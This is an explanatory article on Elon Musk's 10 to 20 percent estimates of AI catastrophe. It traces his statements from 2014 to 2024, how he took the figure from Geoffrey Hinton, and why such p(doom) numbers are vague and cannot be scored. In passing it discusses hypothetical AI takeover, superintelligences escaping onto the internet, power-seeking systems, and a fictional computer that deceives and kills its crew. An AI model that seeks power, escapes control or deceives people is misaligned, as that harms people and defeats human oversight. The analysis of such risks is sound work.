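# Elon Musk's 10 to 20 percent estimates of AI catastrophe

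## What a percentage for AI catastrophe states and leaves out

In March 2024 Elon Musk told the Abundance Summit, a technology conference, that there was "some chance" that AI "will end humanity". He put the chance at "about 10% or 20%", as quoted in TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*. Musk has repeated this range many times since, on stages and podcasts, and journalists now list it beside the estimates of Nobel laureates and laboratory heads. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), an explainer from a week in September 2026 when the odds of human extinction were widely covered in the news, lists Musk's estimate as around 20 percent, with no date. A newcomer might ask whether anybody calculated that number, and how anyone would find out if it was wrong.

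### Where p(doom) comes from

People in the field call such a number a p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The forum post *Disambiguating Doom* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which includes anything that would wipe out Earth's intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An existential catastrophe can therefore be a future in which people survive but have no say over their own affairs.

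The oldest known use of "p(doom)" is in a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler left in May 2009 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. Tyler, a sceptic, asked why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently, and one of his guesses was that doom sells. For more than a decade afterwards, the term was shorthand among the forum's regulars and some AI researchers.

In 2023, the term p(doom) spread beyond the forum. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, and Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, left Google and began to warn about the technology. By December, Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) was calling p(doom) the morbid question of the tech world, and the New York Times was calling it a "morbid new statistic", as Shendruk recalls in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026). Business Insider also described p(doom) as a way to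 signal an opinion, and some forum members had come to dislike it for that reason. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King (2024) complained that the term had become a badge, with people who worry about AI celebrating when somebody powerful uses it and everyone else finding it easy to mock.

### Outcome, time horizon, conditions, method

King's other, more serious complaint was ambiguity. The speaker has to state an outcome, a time horizon, the conditions and a method before anyone can check a probability or even disagree with it properly.

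A percentage for AI catastrophe depends heavily on which outcome it covers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists human extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation as the usual meanings of doom. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sorts them in much the same way and adds that they cannot be ranked by death toll, since people could permanently lose control of their future without a massacre. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), published several estimates together. He gave about a 50 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about a 20 percent chance of an AI takeover. The newspaper headline that followed gave 50 percent as the chance of "doom".

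People can also give different percentages when they expect the same outcome. A commenter under King's post imagines Alice, whose p(doom) is 90 percent, and Bob, whose is 5 percent. Both think AI will very probably take control away from humans, and neither thinks it's likely to kill everyone. Their numbers differ because only Alice counts the loss of control as doom.

A percentage can also leave out the time frame. King separates "within 5-10 years" from "within 80-200 years" and notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means at any point in the future. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, specified a time frame in a September 2026 post that put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) credits the post with much of that week's uproar.

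Conditions are whatever the speaker takes for granted. The commonest is that somebody builds superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. Leaving aside catastrophes from weaker systems, the arithmetic is

P(catastrophe) = P(superintelligence) × P(catastrophe | superintelligence),

where the vertical bar means "given". Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, arrived at about 20 percent in 2023, partly from a 50 percent chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade. Someone who thinks that certain, and accepts the rest of Bengio's reasoning, ought to be nearer 40. A less obvious condition concerns what people do about the danger. One speaker may say 1 percent because she expects governments to step in, another may say 50 because he imagines nobody lifting a finger, and the two could favour identical laws.

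*The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that no standard method exists, but a speaker can still explain how they reached their figure. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) contains a good example of an estimate with all four parts. The outcome is an existential catastrophe from AI systems that seek power, the date is 2070, and Carlsmith sets out the argument as a chain of premises with a probability for each. His overall figure in May 2022 was above 10 percent. He called his view of the premises unstable and subjective, and he warned that because people shy away from very high probabilities, each extra premise tends to drag the product down. (Three premises at 90 percent each give 73 percent, and six give 53 percent.) Still, a reader who disagrees with Carlsmith can identify the premise they dispute, which they couldn't do if he had given only a figure such as 20 percent.

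### One number, altered four times

A hypothetical engineer might say "20 percent" and mean a 20 percent chance that AI kills every human being by 2100, given that somebody builds superintelligence. She multiplied three guesses: 80 percent that such a system would seek power, 50 percent that safeguards would then fail, and 50 percent that the failure would kill everyone. Her estimate could still be 20 percent with a different outcome, deadline, condition, or method.

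| What changes | What "20 percent" now means | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | AI takes control from humanity for good, whether or not anyone dies | If half of such takeovers kill everyone, her risk of extinction is 10 percent |
| Time horizon | AI kills everyone within ten years | At a steady rate the yearly risk is about 2.2 percent, up from 0.3, and the total by 2100 is about 81 percent |
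| Condition | AI kills everyone by 2100, with nothing taken for granted | If she gives even odds that anyone builds superintelligence by then, her risk once someone does is 40 percent |
| Method | The average answer of five colleagues, four of whom said 1 percent and one 96 | None of the five believes 20 percent, and the middle answer is 1 |

In his March 2024 statement, Musk specified the outcome, the end of humanity, but no date or condition. The only basis he gave for the percentage was that he agreed with Hinton.

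### A belief, a model result, a survey average

A percentage doesn't show how someone arrived at it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) consider how a forecaster might justify one to a skeptic. Insurers count past accidents among similar drivers. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can relate an asteroid's size to how often one that size hits. They can combine these records with physics to estimate the frequency of impacts large enough to cause a global catastrophe, which nobody has ever seen. AI extinction has no past cases and no theory that anyone trusts to that degree, so a percentage for it is the forecaster's own judgement, a degree of belief.

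Most p(doom)s are of this kind, and nothing in Musk's sentence suggests that his is different. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Hinton similarly told CNN, in remarks that Axios quotes, that people who offer such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling".

Even if the estimate is a gut feeling, a listener can learn from "10 to 20 percent" that the speaker neither dismisses the danger nor expects it, which is useful when some people answer 0.1 percent and others 90. It is less clear how alarmed the listener should be. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15 percent, the middle of Musk's range. Axios explains that inside an AI laboratory, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, whereas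 almost anyone outside one would refuse to board a plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing.

A model result is different because it follows from stated inputs by stated steps. The inputs may still be guesses, even if the steps are impeccable. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) split p(doom) into four component probabilities for use in an economic model. They had only rough guesses for these probabilities, loosely tied to experts' private estimates from a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI. They sensibly decline to make predictions on that basis. Citing the model to support those same experts would be circular.

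When AI Impacts, a research project, surveyed AI researchers in 2023 about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the mean answer was 14.4 percent and the median was 5 percent, so a minority with high numbers pulled the mean up. The average is decent evidence of what the group thinks, so Shendruk goes a little too far in thinking that averaging merely turns many baseless numbers into a single baseless number. But the group may still be wrong. Averaging cancels errors only when they point in different directions, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that these errors don't, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and then spend their days among others who believe the same.

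None of this settles whether to ignore such numbers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities from expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned NASA before the fatal 1986 launch even though they had no large statistical trials to rely on. The argument seems right, and Narayanan and Kapoor object only to basing public policy on extinction forecasts, not to making them as an academic exercise. But the *Challenger* engineers could name the part they feared would fail, the rubber seals in the booster joints, and explain why cold weather increased the danger. Their warning included reasons that NASA could have examined, which a percentage alone does not.

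### Why nobody can score an extinction forecast

Weather forecasters earn trust through their track records. One common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the day stays dry, a forecaster who said 20 percent for rain scores 0.2² = 0.04, and one who said 1 percent scores 0.0001. A single day proves very little, but over hundreds of days, a forecaster whose 20 percent forecasts come true about a fifth of the time will score better than one whose percentages are off.

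Human extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to record it. If anyone is left to score the forecasts, the lowest one scores best, whether or not it was sensible. The psychologist Philip Tetlock dealt with vague expert predictions by tying each one to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford writes in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) that this is "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the prediction is the death of all humans. Musk's figure also has no deadline, so there is no date on which to check it.

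Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good record on other questions can support a forecast of AI catastrophe, since skill at predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting an event unlike any election. They also show how hard it is to detect a forecaster who exaggerates rare dangers. Suppose two people know the true probability of everything, but one never gives an estimate below 1 percent. That person is the worse forecaster, but confidently telling the two apart would take roughly a trillion forecasts each with the Brier score, or about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes more heavily.

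Harford reports that Tetlock is now trying to get around this problem. He is part of a project in which AI forecasters give odds on AI disasters of many sizes, starting from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can observe losses of that size, so we might learn something about forecasts of large disasters from the record on small ones. That record might not help if superintelligence would fail in ways that weaker systems never do.

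### What Musk is in a position to know

Musk runs SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and later fell out bitterly with its head, Sam Altman. In 2023 he founded a competitor, xAI, which makes the Grok models and has been part of SpaceX since February 2026.

Musk's career has placed him well to know what it costs to train a large model, how quickly each version improves on the last, and how hard the companies compete. Fortune (2025) describes him presenting Grok 4 in person and marvelling at a year's progress. This knowledge helps in estimating how soon very capable systems might arrive, and perhaps how careful their makers will be in a race. It helps much less in estimating whether a system more intelligent than its makers would turn against them, since nobody has built one. Musk is an executive and engineer, without a background in AI safety research or a scored record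 as a forecaster.

It isn't obvious who would estimate the risk better. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), Gold objects that most people take a percentage from someone with the right job title for an expert estimate, though no field has a track record of predicting extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point to research in which specialists in a subject forecast worse than people trained in forecasting. Hinton, the specialist Musk said he agreed with, recently told the BBC that 10 percent was "not unreasonable". Harford notes that Hinton also said "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

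## Musk's warnings before 2024, mostly without a percentage

Musk had been warning about AI for almost ten years before he began to put the risk at 10 to 20 percent. He nearly always described the danger in words, and his only known percentage from those years, given in 2017, was for a different question.

### 2014: the demon and the ten-year limit

In August 2014 Musk tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *Elon Musk* (Entis, 2014) reports the tweet alongside a warning about a Terminator-like future that he had given CNBC in June. His most famous warning came on October 24, when an audience member asked him about AI at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*, Musk replied that if he had to guess at our biggest existential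 threat, "it's probably that", and that he was increasingly inclined to want regulatory oversight. He then compared AI developers to the man in the stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon, which Musk said "doesn't work out".

Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, wrote that Musk had issued this warning "in no uncertain terms", but Musk's sentence included "if I had to guess" and "probably". Musk was also ranking threats, which doesn't imply a probability. If every other threat to humanity had a one in a million chance of happening, AI could be the biggest at two in a million. The demon comparison suggests a much higher probability, since in those stories the summoner always loses. Musk's answer is therefore compatible with almost any p(doom). More than a decade later, in July 2026, Afifi-Sabet (2026)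 presented the line as a quote of the day in *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'*.

Later in 2014, Musk wrote in a comment on Edge.org, a website where scientists and writers discuss ideas, that "the risk of something seriously dangerous happening is in the five year timeframe", and then, "10 years at most". The comment soon disappeared. According to SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI*, Musk had meant it to be private, and it became public through a misunderstanding. SlashGear's copy has "artificial general intelligence", meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, while the copy in International Business Times' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* has only "artificial intelligence". The difference matters little because both copies include Musk's note that he wasn't referring to narrow AI. The comment doesn't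 mention robots, but Business Insider's *ELON MUSK* had a headline announcing killer robots within five years.

Five years from the comment was 2019, and ten was late 2024. In 2017, the technology site TNW declared that we had passed the first part of the prediction "limbs intact", although only three of the five years had gone by. Reese, a sceptic who looked back at the comment in Entrepreneur, thought the kind of AI seen in films was a century or more away.

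Whether the prediction failed depends on what Musk meant by "something seriously dangerous". The comment goes on to discuss companies that hope to keep bad digital superintelligences from escaping onto the internet. If he meant such an escape, it didn't happen by the deadline, since nobody had built a superintelligence by the end of 2024. Fortune's *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance that AI* (2024) reported that he was giving odds on AI going bad that October, so he still treated the danger as lying ahead. But a defender could count AI-assisted fraud as seriously dangerous, or point out that Musk placed the *risk* within ten years, and a risk can exist without anything happening. His other claim, that progress was incredibly fast, has held up much better than Reese's figure of a century.

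### 2017: a "five to 10 percent chance of success"

In November 2017, Rolling Stone published a cover profile of Musk by the journalist Neil Strauss, who wrote in his announcement of the piece, *The Most Important Person of Our Generation*, that he had spent nine months in and out of Musk's world. The profile included a remark Musk made to the staff of Neuralink, his company developing brain-computer implants. As Futurism's *Elon Musk Claims We Only Have a 10 Percent Chance* relayed it, efforts to make AI safe had only "a five to 10 percent chance of success".

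Taken literally, the remark implies a 90 to 95 percent chance of failure, at least four and a half times the top of the range Musk has given since March 2024. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that he became much more optimistic in between. At the time, TNW interpreted the remark even more boldly, as a prediction that AI is "probably going to kill us all".

That doesn't follow, because failing to make AI safe isn't the same outcome as everybody dying. The two are related by

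P(catastrophe) = P(safety efforts fail) × P(catastrophe | safety efforts fail),

if we ignore catastrophes that happen even though the efforts succeed. With a 90 to 95 percent chance of failure, the total comes to between 10 and 20 percent if the second factor is somewhere between about 11 and 22 percent. So a person could consistently hold both of Musk's views, provided they thought that humanity would survive unsafe AI about four times out of five or more. That would be an unusual position, and it fits badly with the story about the demon.

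The figures may also be compatible because Musk gave the low odds of success to Neuralink employees. Futurism describes him as convinced that people need to merge with machines to survive, and Neuralink exists to make that possible. In 2016 he said that even in the benign case, we would be like "a pet, or a house cat" beside an ultra-intelligent AI. If "success" meant making AI safe without brain implants, the low odds were a reason for Neuralink to exist, and the chance of catastrophe with working implants might be far lower. A founder might also be expected to quote such odds to employees who were building the alternative.

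It's hard to know which reading is right. Futurism and TNW both quote Musk only on the odds, and "efforts to make AI safe" is their own wording for what might succeed. Musk gave no time frame, and "safe" could cover anything from preventing extinction to preventing accidents. It would be a mistake to treat the 2017 figure and the later ones as a trend. Still, the remark fits poorly with the idea that Musk has always thought the danger real but fairly unlikely.

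### 2023: six occasions and no percentage

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development, and in July he launched xAI. Between April and November he spoke about AI catastrophe on six prominent occasions.

The first was an interview with Tucker Carlson of Fox News, recorded on April 13 and broadcast on April 17. Musk told Carlson that AI was more dangerous than mismanaged aircraft design or bad car production because it had the potential for "civilization destruction". Fox News' *Elon Musk to Tucker Carlson* also includes his comment on the odds: "however small one may regard that probability, but it is non-trivial". Carlson asked whether it was conceivable that AI could take control and make decisions for people, with no way to turn it off. Musk replied, "Yeah, absolutely". The headline of Daily Caller News Foundation's *Elon Musk Tells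 Tucker Carlson AI Could ‘Absolutely’ Take Control Of Civilization* omits that Carlson had asked only whether this was conceivable. In the same interview, Musk announced his plan for a ChatGPT rival called TruthGPT, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023).

On May 16, David Faber of CNBC asked Musk "what percentage" he gave the chance that AI would destroy humanity. They were speaking live at Tesla's factory in Austin, Texas, just after the company's annual meeting. Musk didn't give a number, according to the transcript from CNBC (2023). He said people call the arrival of human-level AI a singularity because it's so hard to predict what comes after it. He said there was a "strong probability" that AI would make life much better and "some chance that it goes wrong and destroys humanity", and added, "Hopefully that chance is small, but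 it's not zero."

With the word "hopefully", Musk was expressing a hope that the chance was small, not estimating it. The Hill's *Musk* (2023) quoted the answer accurately under a headline about a chance that AI "goes wrong and destroys humanity", but left out Faber's question, so its readers couldn't tell that Musk had just been invited to give a percentage and hadn't given one.

Musk gave no date for AI destroying humanity that afternoon, though he did make a dated forecast about Tesla. He told Faber that it looked as though the company's cars would drive themselves fully "this year", while admitting to "somewhat of a pathological optimism". That forecast could be checked at the end of the year, and it turned out to be wrong.

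A week later, on May 23, he told business leaders at the Wall Street Journal's CEO Council that there was "a non-zero chance of it going Terminator", according to *Elon Musk weighs in on a Google and Microsoft search rival* (Prakash, 2023). He called the annihilation of humanity "a small likelihood" but again "not zero", this time estimating that the chance was small rather than hoping it was.

He also described milder outcomes to the same audience. Fox Business' *Elon Musk raises concerns over advanced AI* quotes him on the risk that AI "either eliminates or constrains humanity's growth". According to Business Insider, he told his interviewer, Thorold Barker, that AI might take control to keep humans safe and become an "uber-nanny". Under Bostrom's definition, permanent rule by such an AI could also count as an existential catastrophe. Musk applied "small likelihood" only to annihilation,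 so his p(doom) would remain unknown even if we knew how small he meant.

Musk made the September remark in Washington on the 13th, as he left a closed discussion of AI that Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer had arranged for more than 60 senators and the heads of the largest technology companies. He was speaking to reporters outside, not testifying to the Senate. Mediaite's *‘Is AI Going To Kill Us All?!’* (2023) says Hillary Vaughn of Fox Business yelled that question at him. He answered "I hope not", and then advised thinking of the future as "a series of probabilities as opposed to certainties". Fox Business' *Musk says AI industry needs a ‘referee’* (2023) quotes him as saying the chance that AI would kill us all was "above zero", though "I think it's low". Fortune (2023) cites an unnamed person who recalled that, inside the room, Musk talked off the cuff about data centers big enough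 to see from space and about having raised the risks of superintelligence with senior officials in China.

On October 31 Musk explained on Joe Rogan's podcast how AI might acquire the goal of killing people, which his warnings usually left out. He argued that some environmentalists think the world would be better with no humans in it, and that programmers could build such values into an AI without meaning to. Chinook Observer's *Elon Musk reveals his greatest fear about artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes his name for the result, an "accidentally extinctionist" AI, and notes that he did not explain how it would carry out the extinction. He thought a good outcome most likely but not guaranteed. Because the danger he described depends on the values developers put in, it is easier to argue with than his bare warnings. A critic can ask whether an AI trained on a political opinion would act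 on it in so extreme a way.

Musk recorded the episode hours before flying to Britain for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, according to The Independent's *Elon Musk*. On November 2 he spoke on stage in London with Rishi Sunak, then the prime minister. He conceded that regulation would be annoying but said that "having a referee is a good thing" (Seal, 2023, *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’*). He compared AI to a genie that grants wishes and said that such stories usually end badly. He told Sunak that AI would most likely be a force for good, but that "the probability of it going bad is not 0%" (Taylor, 2023, *Elon Musk says AI will create a future*). This was the nearest he came to a percentage on any of the six occasions, though "going bad" was vaguer than the destruction of humanity he had talked about in May.

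GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer* (2023) said after the London event that Musk "has long played it both ways" on AI. He did talk about both abundance and annihilation at several of these events, but that isn't a contradiction, because anyone who thinks a good outcome is likely and a terrible one possible should mention both.

### What "not zero" commits a speaker to

"The probability is not zero" excludes only zero, so the probability could be anything from one in a trillion to certainty. Adding "small" or "low" excludes high probabilities but doesn't give a specific upper limit.

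Almost everyone who has considered the matter agrees that the probability of AI catastrophe is above zero. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe us out and puts the risk below 0.01 percent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that superintelligence would kill everyone, puts it above 95 percent. Both could agree with what Musk told Sunak. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is one of the few people who couldn't, because his stated figure is zero.

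There is also a mathematical reason to avoid zero. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E),

where H is the hypothesis and E the evidence. If P(H) starts at zero, the right-hand side is zero whatever the evidence is. A person who assigned exactly zero to an AI takeover would have to go on doing so while the machines marched down the street. Statisticians therefore tend to reserve zero for logical impossibilities. By that standard, "not zero" is true of nearly any event a person can describe, including many that no government should spend a penny on.

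The claim also can't turn out to be wrong, because Musk called catastrophe unlikely but possible, which is consistent with AI destroying humanity or never doing so. Unlike a percentage with a deadline, "not zero" can't even be given a Brier score. "Non-trivial", the word he used with Carlson, commits him to slightly more, because LeCun would presumably reject it, but Musk never said how large a probability has to be to count as non-trivial.

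Musk's interview with Faber shows how little it settles to say that something is "not zero". Discussing fraud in the 2020 US presidential election, Musk said that if 100 million people vote, "the probability that the fraud is zero is zero", and that it was important to acknowledge this. But he then said that the fraud had been too small to change the result. Minutes later, when they discussed AI, he treated "not zero" as a reason to take "whatever actions we can think of".

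The difference between the two cases is the size of the loss. Musk told reporters in September that "the consequences of getting AI wrong are severe" (Fung, *Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg meeting in Washington*). This is a reasonable argument, since a small chance of an enormous loss can deserve more attention than a large chance of a minor one. But it needs at least a rough probability, because two small chances of extinction can call for very different policies. With eight billion people alive, a one in a million chance comes to 8,000 expected deaths, which is a serious problem, though smaller than many that governments already handle. A 1 percent chance comes to 80 million.

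One merit of the phrase is that a speaker can use it without claiming to know more than he does. When Faber asked for a percentage, Musk first replied that nobody can easily predict what follows the arrival of such a machine. That was a good reason not to give a number, and it applied equally well when he gave one ten months later.

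## March 2024: Musk adopts Geoffrey Hinton's 10 or 20 percent

Musk gave the number on March 19, 2024, speaking by video link at the Abundance Summit in Los Angeles. His interviewer was the summit's host, Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University, which runs the summit, and the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs science competitions. Musk has sponsored some of those competitions, according to Observer (2024). Diamandis also wrote *Abundance*, a book about a future in which AI and robots make goods and services far cheaper. He was a friendly interviewer and optimistic about AI, although the program in Singularity University's *2024 Abundance Summit* (2024) includes a talk called "Why Care & Caution are Critical".

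### What Musk said to Diamandis

Musk played on the host organisation's name, saying, "It's called singularity for a reason." He said that once superintelligence arrives, it is "very difficult to predict what will happen next", and that there is some chance it will end humanity. He said he would "probably agree" with Geoffrey Hinton that the chance was "about 10% or 20%", "or something like that", but added that the positive scenario outweighs the negative one.

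Musk hadn't given a percentage when David Faber of CNBC asked for one ten months earlier. It isn't clear whether Diamandis also asked for one, because neither Observer nor the podcast notes in Ray Data Co's *Elon Musk on AGI Safety, Superintelligence, and Neuralink (2024)* (2024) include his question. According to the notes, Musk stated the figure casually about a minute into the recording, with no discussion of how to reduce the risk beyond training AI to be truthful.

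Musk said he "probably" agreed with Hinton, so he wasn't even certain that he agreed. "About" and "or something like that" make the figure looser still, and 20 percent is already twice 10. He also said 10 *or* 20, which sounds more like he was trying to remember a number than describing the limits of his uncertainty. A fair paraphrase is that he thought the chance was well above 1 percent and well below half.

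TechRadar's short quotation of the remark has no condition, but Observer's longer one nearly does, because Musk was talking about what happens after superintelligence arrives. The condition made little difference for him. According to Ray Data Co, he gave even odds that AI would be better than any individual human by the end of 2025, and he expected it to exceed all humans combined by 2029 or 2030. He gave no date for the end of humanity. If superintelligence is nearly certain, the chance of catastrophe given superintelligence is nearly the same as the overall chance of catastrophe.

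His next sentence, about the positive scenario, can mean two things. Ray Data Co takes it to mean that a good outcome is more likely than a bad one. That adds almost nothing, since a 10 to 20 percent chance of the end leaves 80 to 90 percent for everything else. But "outweighs" could also mean that the good future is worth the gamble, which is a much bigger claim. Let G be how good the positive scenario would be compared with having no superintelligence, and L how bad extinction would be. At a 20 percent risk, and counting every other outcome as the good one, the gamble pays on average only if

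0.8 × G > 0.2 × L, or G > L/4.

At 10 percent, G has to exceed only a ninth of L. Musk illustrated G with Diamandis's book and Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which people live in plenty alongside machines far cleverer than they are, but he didn't compare G with L. Somebody who thinks extinction would also destroy thousands of years of future lives might reject the gamble at either percentage.

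To reduce the risk, Musk wanted developers to make AI as truthful and curious as possible and never force it to lie. His example was the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a spaceship's computer has orders to deceive the crew and ends up killing them. This proposal gives no basis for the figure of 10 or 20 percent. It's also incomplete as a safety plan, since an honest AI could still have terrible goals.

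### What Hinton had said by then

Musk relied on Hinton for the percentage, but Hinton had avoided giving a number for most of the previous year. In a CBS interview published on March 25, 2023, the interviewer asked him whether one could put a number on the chance of AI wiping out humanity. Hinton laughed and said it was somewhere between "naught percent and 100 percent", and then that it was "not inconceivable" (*Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, 2023).

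That May, a journalist pressed Hinton for specifics in The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*. Hinton said he didn't want to give a number. Summarising Pascal in what he called "a very sloppy way", he then said that somebody facing two alternatives with very little understanding should say 50 percent. The rule is sloppy because its answer depends on how we divide the alternatives. If we split survival into survival with our freedom and survival without it, the same rule gives extinction a probability of one third.

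In October 2023 Hinton told an audience at the University of Toronto that his best guess was that AI systems "will take over" and that he hoped he was wrong, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk on responsible* (2023). He gave no percentage, but a best guess is normally what a person thinks is more likely than the alternatives.

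Hinton's statement closest to Musk's came a month before the summit. He gave the Romanes Lecture at Oxford on February 19, 2024 (University of Oxford, *Romanes Lecture*, 2024). Before the lecture, he told a Financial Times columnist that if he were advising governments, he would tell them there was a 10 percent chance that AI would "wipe out humanity in the next 20 years", and that he thought this "a reasonable number".

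Musk and Hinton describe the same outcome, since ending humanity and wiping it out are the same thing, but Hinton specified 20 years and Musk gave no period. Spread evenly, 10 percent over 20 years is a risk of about 0.5 percent a year. Musk's estimate can't be converted to an annual risk without a period. Hinton also said 10 percent, while Musk said 10 or 20. Musk might have misremembered, perhaps mixing up the 20 years with the percentage, or he might have heard a higher figure from Hinton in private or in a less noticed public remark.

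Hinton may have chosen 10 percent as a figure he could defend in public while privately believing the risk was higher. He introduced it with "If I were advising governments," which is an odd way to state one's own opinion, and four months earlier he had guessed that AI would take over.

### Hinton's session at the same summit

Hinton also spoke at the Abundance Summit, in a discussion with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, but the order of the recordings suggests that Musk spoke first and so wasn't agreeing with something Hinton had just said there. Singularity University lists Musk's recording as the summit's second episode and Hinton's as the eighth, though the episodes may not be in speaking order.

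The content of the discussion is better evidence. The notes in Ray Data Co's *Ray Kurzweil & Geoff Hinton Debate the Future of AI* (2024) record one probability from Hinton, a 50 percent chance of superintelligence within five to 20 years, and none for extinction. They also record his worry that AI would have no incentive to merge with humanity, and his firm opposition to releasing powerful models for anybody to modify. The notes are not a transcript of the 29-minute session, so Hinton could have mentioned a chance of extinction in passing, but the figure he is known to have given there is not an estimate of the risk Musk was describing.

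The best match for Musk's range comes from a question-and-answer session with Hinton published in June 2024. Hinton said he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50 percent, but he knew people who thought it was lower, and 10 to 20 percent was a plausible figure that took into account the opinions of everybody he knew. Musk can't have been quoting this, because it came three months after the summit. Hinton may already have been thinking this way in March, which would fit with his remark about advising governments, but that's a guess.

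*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, quotes the "more than 50 percent" from Hinton's June answer but leaves out the lower, adjusted range.

### Two names, one estimate

By September 2026, Axios was listing Hinton at 10 to 20 percent, Musk at up to 20 percent, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, at 25 percent for things going "really, really badly". PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* also has separate entries for Hinton and Musk. A reader of either list naturally takes the estimates as separate judgements that happen to be close.

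Musk's and Hinton's estimates are separate judgements only if the two men reasoned independently. If two doctors examine a patient and both find a tumour, their agreement is strong evidence, but if the second doctor only reads the first one's notes and says "I probably agree", that agreement adds little.

Statisticians have a simple formula for this. Suppose two people's estimates each have a typical squared error of σ², and ρ is the correlation between their errors, running from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they're identical. The squared error of the average is then

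σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2.

If the errors in two people's estimates have correlation ρ, the two estimates are worth 2 / (1 + ρ) independent ones. Averaging them halves the expected squared error when ρ is 0 and gives no improvement when ρ is 1. When ρ is 0.5, they are worth about one and a third independent estimates. Nobody knows ρ for Musk and Hinton, but it is presumably near 1, because Musk gave his percentage by citing Hinton's.

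Double counting can also shift an average. Suppose a newspaper prints five estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction this century. A professor says 20 percent, and an entrepreneur says he agrees with her. A programmer, an economist and a forecaster say 5, 3 and 2 percent. None of these three has discussed the question with anyone else on the list. Suppose also that the professor's own view is 50 percent, but she gave a lower estimate out of respect for colleagues who disagree.

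| | As printed | Entrepreneur removed | Professor's own view restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Entrepreneur | 20 | – | – |
| Programmer | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Economist | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Forecaster | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 10 | 7.5 | 15 |

Removing the borrowed figure lowers the average by a quarter. Replacing the professor's 20 percent with her own view then doubles the average. Her 20 percent already included other people's opinions, so averaging it with theirs counts those opinions twice. That adjusted figure is the right one for finding out what the professor concludes, but not for combining her judgement with her colleagues'.

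Double counting can make the danger look smaller as well as greater. With Hinton and Musk both at 15 percent, the middle of their range, and Amodei at 25, the average is about 18 percent. Without Musk it is 20. The three men aren't describing quite the same outcome, so neither average means very much. Double counting more reliably raises confidence, since three names look like more evidence than two.

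Musk had credited his estimate to Hinton, but Hinton's later remarks could give the impression that the two men reached it independently. In June 2024, Benzinga quoted Hinton as saying that he disagreed with much of what Musk said but agreed that the threat was real. *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in April 2025 he told CBS he was in the "unfortunate position of happening to agree with Elon Musk" that there was "sort of" a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI taking over. The outcome had also changed from the end of humanity to a takeover, which some people might survive.

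### The case for deferring to Hinton

Musk may still have been right to answer as he did. A person outside a field usually does better to repeat a leading researcher's estimate than to invent one, and Hinton spent decades developing the methods behind today's systems. Musk also named his source, so anyone who wanted the reasoning could look up Hinton's.

Musk had been warning about AI long before Hinton did, so his worry was clearly his own, though he probably took the number from Hinton. In 2023 he had called the chance "small" and "low", which is just about compatible with 10 percent. So his agreement is worth a little as evidence. He ran an AI company and could instead have said that Hinton was exaggerating, as Yann LeCun does.

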